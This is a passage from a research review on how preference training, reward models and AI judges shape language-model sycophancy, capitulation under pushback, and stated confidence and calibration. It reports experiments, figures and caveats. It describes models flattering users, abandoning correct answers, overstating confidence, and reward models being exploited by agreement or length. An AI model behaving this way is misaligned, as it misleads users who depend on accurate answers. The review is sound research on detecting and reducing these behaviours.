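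Human labels are also unstable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices. On some trials, the page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and many justified a choice they had not made. They also agreed with the HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time. Random errors would shrink the gap between agreeable and challenging responses, so the figures above may understate what raters consistently prefer. But if the instructions or page layout influence raters' choices, they may account for part of the gap.

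### Flattery in advice

Advice often has no single correct answer, so Cheng and colleagues looked for social sycophancy. They compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets, along with 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4o to label whether each response validated the user's feelings or perspective, gave indirect guidance, or accepted the user's framing without question.

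| | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Gives indirect guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The first two differences are statistically significant but small, and there is no significant difference in framing. The comparison also does not show why a response won. A validating answer might be longer or better written, and some users who asked for advice may have needed reassurance. One of the three advice datasets, UltraFeedback, uses GPT-4's ratings, so the advice figures do not reflect human preferences alone.

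### Whether users approve of sycophantic assistants

In two 2026 studies, people rated assistants after using them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The baseline had no such instructions. Participants discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, and then rated the assistant on five-point scales.

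The accuracy-first version scored 0.78 points below the baseline for respect, 0.64 below for satisfaction and 0.52 below for trust. But it was the most reliable in a separate test that repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, finishing with 82% right, compared with 60% for the baseline and 9% for the strongly sycophantic version. The sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated views at least 72% of the time on three opinion benchmarks.

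Users may have disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed. The policy questions also had no right answers, so no user was knowingly choosing a pleasant falsehood over the truth.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 1,500 participants. Each person faced ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and stated which way they were leaning. Some then consulted an ordinary chatbot, and others a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't, compared with 59 points for the sycophantic chatbot.

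Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.10). Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found that the ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as their average. They suggest that current assistants may already offer roughly as much validation as users want.

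Both studies indicate that making an ordinary assistant more flattering doesn't improve its ratings. Training for approval may therefore stop making a model more agreeable once it is agreeable enough. But people rated a single assistant after a whole conversation, whereas preference training usually relies on comparisons between individual responses. A slightly warmer answer could win such a comparison even if a consistently flattering assistant would annoy its users.

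### Reward models and agreement

Reward models learn from human comparisons, but they may learn a cruder rule than the one raters follow. Sharma and colleagues used the same misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored the convincing endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the endorsement below a correction that explained the mistake, although the endorsement still won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95% may therefore reflect a preference for full answers over terse ones.

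Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap from their theory more directly. They added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first, and public reward models scored all 128. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts, the figure mentioned earlier. The share was similar for reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer instead of suggesting a wrong one.

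These reward models favored the correction on most prompts, but training could still raise agreement overall, because large reward gaps on a few prompts can outweigh small ones on many. The two instructions may also have changed the style of the answers. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length, and they note that the reward models might score an encouraging or assertive tone higher. Some prompts also gave the model nothing to correct. In one, the user suggests that the answer to "What is your favorite color?" is blue.

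A reward model might also favor a wrong answer simply because it cannot identify the right one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) rules this out by keeping only questions on which the reward model scores the correct answer highest when the user has expressed no view. It then measures agreement with incorrect and correct suggestions separately. It places agreement with users among the biases that are hard to fix with simple linear corrections, because the direction that represents the bias inside the reward model coincides with the one that represents the reward.

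*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) used a linear classifier on the reward model's internal activations to detect sycophancy and penalized the answers it flagged. Optimizing against this corrected reward made answers less sycophantic. Optimizing against the uncorrected reward model, Starling-RM, also reduced sycophancy, though by less, so not every reward model pushes toward agreement.

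In all of these measurements, an apparent preference for agreement may be partly a preference for length. Lamparth and colleagues describe work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which sycophantic answers and needlessly long ones exploited a reward model in nearly the same way, and a detector for one also worked on the other.

### AI judges and agreement

An AI judge's preferences depend partly on the criteria in its prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues began with 3,602 values based on a study of real conversations between people and AI, and searched for those most likely to make a judge favor sycophantic responses. The 20 they selected include supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. A judge can turn "supportive" into a criterion that rewards validation and penalizes correction, even though none of these values requires agreeing with a false claim. The result shows that a harmless-sounding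 rubric can favor sycophancy, but it doesn't show how often rubrics do, because the team looked for the worst cases. In their training experiment, such rubrics increased inappropriate agreement only modestly.

AI judges can also give in to social pressure. Wu asked fifteen models to compare responses from HH-RLHF and explain their choices, then pressured them to switch. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median model gave in 91% of the time. Forgetting the original choice does not explain this, because nine of the fifteen models accepted Wu's claim at most 1.5% of the time when calmly and falsely told that they had chosen the other response.

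This result raises a concern about conversations in which the user pushes back, because a judge that gives way to pressure may also fail to penalize an assistant that does. It does not show that AI judges favor agreement in routine judgments, since nobody normally argues with the judge during training.

### Human raters and confidence

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that models are overconfident because raters reward fluent, confident answers and penalize admissions of uncertainty, which teaches models to assert things whether or not they know them. The paper doesn't measure this effect, and the direct evidence about what people reward is more mixed.

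*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) includes a small test in which nine people checked answers against reference answers. Three saw 100 answers with neutral wording, three saw the same answers with phrases such as "I am confident that", and three saw them with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The groups' grading accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, respectively, so the wording made almost no difference when graders had a reference answer.

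Raters often lack such a reference. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that participants in every language tested relied too heavily on strongly worded answers and were at high risk of accepting wrong ones. Relying on an answer is different from preferring it, but a rater who believes a false answer because it sounds confident will probably not mark it down for being false.

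Human raters do not seem to punish tentative wording everywhere. In Cheng and colleagues' results on advice, preferred responses gave indirect guidance, a measure that includes hedging, more often than rejected ones (47% against 41% in HH-RLHF, for example). However, raters may welcome softened advice about a friendship but still dislike an admission of doubt about a fact such as a date.

### Reward models and confidence

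The result for reward models is clearer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used RewardBench, a set of prompts each paired with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction explaining a numerical confidence scale and appended a confidence score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher one, for both the better and the worse responses. When the researchers gave the worse response a high score and the better response a low one, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than without scores.

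These reward models reasonably favored high confidence in good answers, but they did not favor low confidence in bad ones, as a reward that encouraged calibration would. If nothing else changes, an assistant that maximizes such a reward should claim full confidence every time. The test measures calibration imperfectly, because a response can lose in RewardBench for reasons other than being wrong. Few users ask for a numerical confidence score, so the preference also might not carry over to ordinary wording.

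Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. A preference for longer answers may partly offset this, because models often write more when they are uncertain, adding qualifications and explanations. This might help explain why stated confidence rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalized long answers.

### AI judges and hedged answers

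The human grading test described above was part of *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, a larger study of AI judges. The study introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds confident or hedging phrases to answers without changing their substance. In one task, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the answer to grade. The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4 answers that human annotators had marked correct.

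| Judge | Neutral wording | Confident phrase added | Hedge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges accepted hedged answers least often, even though they could see the correct answer. The exception, GPT-4-turbo, accepted hedged answers slightly more often. No judge favored confident wording over neutral wording, and some penalized it, contrary to the simple account, which predicts that confident wording should win.

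Awkward phrasing may explain part of the penalty. One altered answer states that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which few people would write. Some hedges were also unusually strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could mistake for a refusal.

Hedges also made judges less likely to accept wrong answers. When GPT-4o was the judge, a hedge lowered the acceptance of correct answers from 92.7% to 73.7% and of wrong answers from 17.9% to 11.4%. Because acceptance fell in both cases, an assistant seeking GPT-4o's approval would do better without the hedge, however unsure it was.

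In EMBER's second task, the judge chooses between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. GPT-4o picked the correct one 93.3% of the time when both had neutral wording, and 88.3% of the time when only the correct one contained a hedge. For the small Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%. Adding a confident phrase to the incorrect response made Llama less likely to choose it, raising accuracy to 52.2%.

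A judge's preference against hedging can reverse its ranking of two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. With hedges added to its answers, GPT-4o won only 22.8%. Training a model against judges like this would be more likely to remove "I'm not sure" than to add "definitely". The model could still be overconfident, since users can't tell from a plain statement that the answer is a guess.

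The larger judges were generally less sensitive to these phrases, and the strongest one tested dates from 2024, so the effect may differ in size for today's models. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found similar cases with newer Llama models grading job interview answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a score of 1 to a candidate who said of feedback, "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow". Llama-3.3-70B gave a 2 to an equally tentative answer about balancing speed and accuracy. In their explanations, the judges fairly criticized the answers as lacking detail or too general, so these examples can't show whether hedging or vagueness lowered the scores.

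### From a biased judge to a changed model

Selecting responses with a judge that sometimes favors sycophancy doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic. The Claude 2 reward model preferred endorsements of misconceptions to bare corrections 95% of the time. But when Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best response from an earlier Anthropic model, choosing from more responses, up to 32, made that model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. This may be because the responses a model writes are very different from the pairs researchers construct for an audit.

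The starting model also matters. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic and again used the Claude 2 reward model to select from 4,096 of its responses. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a judge that always preferred truthful responses. The reward model therefore often selected a sycophantic response when a truthful one was available.

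Strong optimization can also magnify a small bias, as the earlier calculations showed. If the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons when the user is wrong, the reward gap would be about 0.36. That win rate is the same as the average for untied pairs in HH-RLHF. Agreement with a false belief would then rise from 30% to 38% at β = 1 and to 72% at β = 5. An audit can estimate the gap, but it can't show how hard a developer will optimize or how often the starting model agrees.

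An audit can also miss the risk that rewarding warranted agreement teaches a model to agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues see this risk in datasets full of valid claims, and it could arise even if no rater preferred unwarranted agreement.

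## Training experiments on agreement with users

Training experiments can show whether a judge's preferences change a model's behavior. When researchers varied an AI judge's criteria, inappropriate agreement changed by only a few percentage points. When they varied which models wrote the preferred and rejected answers, capitulation ranged from under 1% to 38%. Sycophancy fell in some of these experiments and rose in others, so preference training does not consistently increase or reduce it.

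### Changing an AI judge's criteria

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a training experiment on the 20 values they had picked as likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote a grading rubric for each value. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but several of the rubrics nearly required it. The one for social harmony rewards responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposite rubric, which for supportiveness rewards appropriate doubt and penalizes false encouragement.

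The team trained 41 copies of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model tuned to follow instructions. Forty copies each had their own rubric, and the other had a judge with no particular value to promote. Each copy wrote eight answers to every training prompt, taken from HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acted as the judge and scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the team used GRPO to train the copy on those scores. After 1,000 steps, each copy answered the same 3,328 messages, which another AI had written to get an assistant to endorse a claim it should question.

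| Judge's rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasizes the value (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasizes the opposite (average of 20) | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, the copy trained to emphasize the value inappropriately agreed with users more often than its counterpart did. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. The average gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000. It was still growing when training ended.

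These effects are small given how blunt some of the rubrics were. Under the user compliance rubric, the judge was supposed to reward responses that "never push back or express disagreement", yet the gap was only 3.7 points. The optimization was probably weak. With 128 responses per step and eight per prompt, the training covered about 16,000 prompts, roughly half of those available. Longer training might widen the gap, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that larger models, other algorithms or a KL penalty might shrink it.

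The consistency across values is better evidence than any single run, because sampling error with 3,328 test messages is about ±1.6 points, close to the average difference between the value-emphasizing copies and the neutral one. The absolute rates are probably somewhat too high, since whenever the grader disagreed with the human majority in its validation test, it had flagged a response the majority accepted. That error should affect all the copies about equally.

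The consistent increase also reflects how the team chose the values. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, emphasizing some values raised inappropriate agreement relative to their opposites, and emphasizing others lowered it. Self-expression, whose rubric rewards responses that make the user feel "understood and validated", raised it. Intellectual objectivity lowered it. The objectivity rubric rewards direct correction of errors, while the rubric for its opposite rewards warmth and affirmation over strict precision.

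All of these figures compare trained copies with one another. They show that a kindly worded rubric can make RLAIF produce a more sycophantic model than a neutral rubric would, but the 37.89% measured after training with the neutral judge could be a rise, a fall or no change from the model before training.

### Preference pairs that contain no obvious sycophancy

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* compares trained models with their starting point, the SFT version of OLMo-3-7B. The paper uses "sycophantic agreement" to mean capitulation. The researchers chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that every model in the study answered correctly. They then challenged each answer in 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proves the answer incorrect, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.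 The starting model switched 12.5% of the time.

OLMo's DPO data come mainly from two sources. For 125,000 pairs, the developers used a shortcut called delta learning, in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. No judge compared the answers, because the method assumes the larger model's are generally better. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 models. The researchers trained separate student models on each source. They also swapped the labels on the delta-learning pairs, so that the smaller model's answers became the chosen ones.

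The table also includes results for six challenges that name a specific wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?". These results are not part of the paper's main findings.

| Model | Gives way when the user only objects | Gives way when the user names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (wrote the chosen answers) | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (wrote the rejected answers) | 0.6% | 59.1% |
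| OLMo-3-7B before DPO | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| After DPO on GPT-4.1's choices | 21.1% | 97.0% |
| After DPO on delta-learning pairs | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| After DPO on the same pairs, labels reversed | 0.6% | 81.7% |

The most direct evidence on training with an AI judge comes from the students trained on GPT-4.1's choices. Their capitulation rose by 8.6 percentage points, although the judge was choosing better answers, not more submissive ones. Training with an AI judge does not always increase capitulation, since the official DPO stage of Tülu 3, another open model, also used AI-judged pairs and slightly reduced it.

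Reversing the labels provides the clearest evidence that the pairs caused the change. With the same prompts and answers, capitulation fell to 0.6% instead of rising to 38.1% (the paper's main text gives 35%). But the reversed model, which had learned to prefer a tiny model's answers, scored 39.3% on the full MMLU test, down from 56.3% before DPO. Part of that drop came from answers that hit the length limit before giving a letter.

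The results differed when the challenge named a wrong option. OLMo already gave way to such challenges 97.5% of the time before DPO, so the rate could hardly rise. After the researchers retrained the SFT version of Tülu 3 on answers from the same two Qwen models, it gave way more often to a bare objection (27.0%, up from 11.4%) but less often to a named wrong option (59.7%, down from 71.4%).

The two Qwen models differ in the same way. The larger one gives in to a bare objection far more often than the smaller one, but slightly less often when the user names a wrong option. The Tülu result therefore supports the idea that student models pick up differences between the models that wrote their training answers. It also means a reported doubling of capitulation may apply to only one kind of pushback.

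### How a trait passes through ordinary answers

DPO adjusts the student as though some reward explained every choice in the data. If one teacher, C, wrote all the chosen answers and another, R, wrote all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

reward(answer) = ln(probability that C writes it ÷ probability that R writes it).

This reward is high for anything C is more likely to write than R. If C explains things better, makes fewer errors and backs down more readily than R, the reward favors all three. The student therefore learns all the differences between its teachers, including unintended ones.

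The earlier reweighting formula gives an estimate of how much training should change the student's switching rate. After a bare objection, Qwen3-32B switches about 23 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B (13.6% against 0.6%) and holds firm 0.87 times as often. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the student's 12.5% chance of switching by 23 and its 87.5% chance of holding firm by 0.87. After rescaling, the predicted switching rate is 79%, or 0.5% with the labels reversed. The trained students switched 38.1% and 0.6% of the time, so the idealized calculation predicts the direction of both changes but greatly overstates the increase.

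The formula doesn't explain why a contrast learned from ordinary requests should affect how a model handles objections. Only about 4% of the pairs come from conversations with several turns, and the researchers found just 11 examples in which a user corrected a factual point, none of which showed the model giving in sycophantically. The change must therefore carry over from other prompts through shared weights. The theory leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

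Learning from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers explains how the student could end up capitulating almost three times as often as the more sycophantic of its teachers. Imitation alone would have pulled it toward 13.6%. The researchers tested imitation by running SFT on only the chosen answers from the full DPO dataset. Capitulation rose to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as that from the official DPO stage, which ended at 31.6%. Six other training methods that use both good and bad examples produced rates of 32% or more.

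### The teachers' behavior or their size

The researchers trained OLMo on answers from many pairs of Qwen, Llama and OLMo 2 models to test whether the teachers' sycophancy predicts the student's. For each pair, they calculated the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen teacher's capitulation rate to the rejected teacher's. This log ratio explained 76% of the variance in the students' capitulation rates.

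The teachers also differed in size, and size predicts the outcome about as well. For the 16 pairs with published rates, the logarithm of the ratio of the teachers' parameter counts gives an R² of about 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the ratio of their capitulation rates. In most pairs the larger teacher was also the more sycophantic one, so the overall correlation can't separate the two explanations. Two sets of teachers can, because in both the larger model capitulated less:

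| Chosen teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Student's rate, from 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

Neither the teachers' behavior nor their size explains the results for all four students. The OLMo 2 results support behavior as the explanation, since the student became more sycophantic when the smaller but more sycophantic model wrote the chosen answers. In the Qwen results, which support size, capitulation nearly doubled when the larger model wrote the chosen answers, even though that model was slightly less sycophantic than the other model.

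The researchers suggest drawing chosen and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B would have met that condition, as would Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, with sycophancy rates of 26.3% and 24.2%. But the student trained to prefer the 3B model's answers reached 21.9%, so developers would still have to test the student itself. All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters and faced only multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may differ for larger models or open-ended conversations.

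### Why removing bad examples barely helped

The researchers first used an AI judge to look for sycophantic examples, because developers could find and delete them if a few thousand had caused the increase. The judge labeled 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected answers as endorsing the user's position. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for true premises.

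On this evidence, the labels rewarded agreement when the user was right and penalized it when the user was wrong. Given the mean reward gap described earlier, training should then reduce agreement with false premises. This prediction and the experiment's result could both hold for the same student, because the experiment measured capitulation and did not test whether the student endorsed false premises in a user's opening message.

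The researchers next filtered the training data using the model's internal activations. They averaged the activations on the test questions before and after DPO, and took the difference as a direction representing the change in behavior. For each training pair, they computed a similar difference between the chosen and rejected answers, then removed the pairs whose differences aligned most strongly with that direction. Removing up to 60,000 pairs did not reduce capitulation. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%.

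They also tried the opposite, selecting the 25,000 delta-learning pairs that best matched an instruction to yield to social pressure. With OLMo's normal training settings, a student trained on these pairs gave in no more often than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. With more aggressive settings, the difference was less than 3 percentage points.

The amount of data mattered more than which examples it contained. Student models trained on random subsets of the delta-learning pairs capitulated 14.3% of the time after 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. Each pair seems to contribute a little, so a developer could inspect every example, find nothing objectionable and still train a model that capitulates more often.

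### Optimizing against a reward model

The experiments above used an AI judge or fixed pairs. Shapira and colleagues tested the remaining method, scoring answers with a reward model. They split their prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N sampling to an SFT version of Llama 3 8B.

A larger N made the selected answers more sycophantic where the reward model favored agreement and less sycophantic where it favored correction. This result tests the theory on a different kind of answer, because the gap came from answers that another model had written under instructions to agree or to correct, whereas best-of-N chose among answers the Llama model gave without such instructions.

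The average can also hide this split. If the reward favors agreement on 35% of prompts, and sycophancy rises by 20 percentage points on those and falls by 10 on the rest, the average rises by only half a point. A reward model that usually favors correction could therefore make sycophancy much worse on particular questions without changing the average.

Shapira and colleagues also compared the SFT model with a version trained by PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF. The PPO version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. The team used public models it had not trained, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the best-of-N test about what caused the difference.

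Results with the Claude 2 reward model were mixed too. Using it to select from more responses made one model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that Sharma and colleagues also found optimizing more strongly against a preference model increased some sycophantic features. One reward can have both effects because it may favor agreeable answers for some kinds of request and corrective answers for others, which an average over all requests would conceal.

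### Training a model to be warm

The rubric experiment can't separate a friendly tone from agreement, because many of its rubrics included both. The courtesy rubric, for instance, describes a response that is warm and never contradicts the user. A judge that favored only the warmth might seem harmless.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), which found that training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy. This suggests that helpfulness training could also make a model more sycophantic if judges prefer friendly answers, even if no judge ever prefers a false statement to a true one. An audit that checks only whether judges reward agreement would not detect this.

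The experiment trains for warmth directly, so it doesn't show how much warmer ordinary preference training makes a model. It also doesn't mean that a colder model will necessarily be less sycophantic. In the rubric experiment, of the 20 copies trained with opposite rubrics, only the one trained to put accuracy ahead of empathy agreed inappropriately more often than the neutral copy. That could be chance, since it was a single run.

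### Training that reduces sycophancy

Training can also reduce sycophancy when the signal favors independence from the user's opinion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) reduced models' tendency to follow a user's opinion on language-processing tasks by fine-tuning them on synthetic data. The linear-probe experiment described earlier also reduced sycophancy by penalizing agreement in the reward. With the 20 rubrics that emphasized the opposite of an agreeable value, inappropriate agreement was about one percentage point lower than with the neutral judge.

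These reductions can come with a tendency to reject valid objections, which the usual tests don't detect. The 3,328 messages in the rubric experiment include no valid claims, so a model that challenged every user would get a perfect score. The capitulation test uses only questions that the model first answered correctly, so a model that never reconsidered an answer would score 0%, just below the 0.6% of the student with reversed labels.

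## Training experiments on confidence, hedging and factual accuracy

Preference-trained models are often overconfident, but experiments that compare a model before and after training seldom find a clear loss of calibration. Stated confidence tends to rise slightly and accuracy often rises more, so expected calibration error (ECE) can fall. Calibration worsened most clearly when a reward model scored answers that included the model's stated confidence. Factual errors rose in some models and fell in others. Rewards for honest confidence can greatly improve calibration with little loss of accuracy, although badly designed ones train models to fail on purpose.

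### Confidence in token probabilities

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer from the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used this measure on MMLU questions, and similar measures on ordinary text and on facts from Wikipedia. They tracked LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, through SFT and then PPO.

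Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generally worsened calibration, and more passes through the data worsened it further. The most damaging data was Alpaca, which an OpenAI model expanded from 175 human-written tasks. Conversations written by volunteers did less damage, perhaps because they were more varied. Three rounds of PPO on the Alpaca-trained model did not significantly increase expected calibration error (ECE) any further. This was RLAIF, although the paper calls it RLHF, because GPT-4 ranked the responses used to train the reward model.

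The PPO result may be due to LoRA rather than to preferences. Zhu and colleagues ran PPO with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA prevented most of the damage to calibration in their SFT experiments, so it may have done the same for PPO. In addition, SFT had already harmed the model's calibration, and PPO might do more harm to a well-calibrated model.

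Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They tested four open models on multiple-choice questions and found expected calibration errors between 0.14 and 0.20. They attribute these errors to "preference collapse", which means that if 60% of raters prefer one answer to another, a preference-trained model may give the favored answer much more than 60% of the probability. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is right.

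These four models can't show how common the problem is, because Xiao and colleagues chose them for their poor calibration. They used another developer's version of Llama 3.1 8B because Meta's version had decent calibration. They also classify one of the four, Vicuna-7B, as trained with RLHF, but describe it as fine-tuned on conversations that users shared. Their main results compare the finished models with repaired copies rather than with the same models before DPO, so the results don't show how much of the error DPO caused.

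In a more controlled comparison, Xie and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B with SFT, GRPO or DPO on the same data from seven benchmarks. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For open-ended tasks, they used the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
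| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but ECE fell under both, and only DPO reduced AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same. The figures fit this explanation for GRPO, which raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and lowered ECE by 2.8. The developer had already trained the starting model with GRPO, so the experiment can't show what a first round of GRPO would do. The training also used benchmark tasks, not judgments of helpfulness.

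SFT harmed calibration in the Alpaca experiment and repaired it in the Qwen experiment, most likely because the training data differed. Alpaca consists of general requests, whereas the Qwen examples came from the same tasks as the test and included practice at judging answers. This fits the theory that SFT produces good calibration only when its examples represent the questions the model will face.

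### Repairing a model's probabilities

Temperature scaling, the repair that takes the least compute, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 spreads the probability more evenly without changing the top answer, so accuracy stays the same. Xiao and colleagues compared this with a short round of SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and their correct answers. The table shows how SFT affected results on new questions from the same datasets.

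| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

The repair did not clearly make answers to general requests worse, as judged by GPT-4. The repaired models won between 46% and 62% of the time against the originals. Calibration also improved on science questions from a different dataset, though temperature scaling did about as well there for Tulu and better for Vicuna.

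Xiao and colleagues explain when such a repair need not reduce accuracy. They define a threshold as the highest accuracy a model with zero ECE can have. A model below this threshold is in the "calibratable" regime, where it can in principle reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. A model above it can reach zero ECE only by losing accuracy. The preference-trained models appeared to fall below the threshold.

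Heavier fine-tuning seemed to push them above it. When training also covered the text of the questions, with a penalty for miscalibration, the Tulu model's accuracy rose to 83.4%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.024 to 0.090. Training on the same text without the penalty produced 90% accuracy and poor calibration. Training on the penalty alone produced an ECE near zero but only 25% accuracy, the same as random guessing among four options.

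The threshold is hard to use because nobody knows its value for a given model. Accurate models can be well calibrated, since a model that was always right and always certain would have an ECE of zero. Most of the gain from heavier training was specific to the training datasets. On the separate science questions, the Tulu model's accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.9%.

### Confidence that the model states

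Training can affect a model's stated confidence and its probabilities differently. Leng and colleagues asked Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, before and after PPO, to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. They tested the models on six datasets, both answering directly and reasoning step by step first.

They conclude that PPO worsened calibration, but their results are mixed. For Mistral, ECE rose in some comparisons and fell in others, mostly by less than 0.02. For Llama, ECE fell in nine of the twelve comparisons. Their charts nevertheless show the trained model's ratings clustering more tightly at the top of the scale.

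Both findings can hold because accuracy also rose. A model's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus its ECE, and equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence. For Llama, the sum rose after PPO in all twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy usually rose by more, so ECE usually fell. The table shows the results for direct answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

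| Llama3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.208 | 92.6% | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 93.7% | 0.582 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% | 0.511 |
| Same requests, retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89.1% | 0.557 |
| Same requests, adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.046 | 81.6% | 0.584 |

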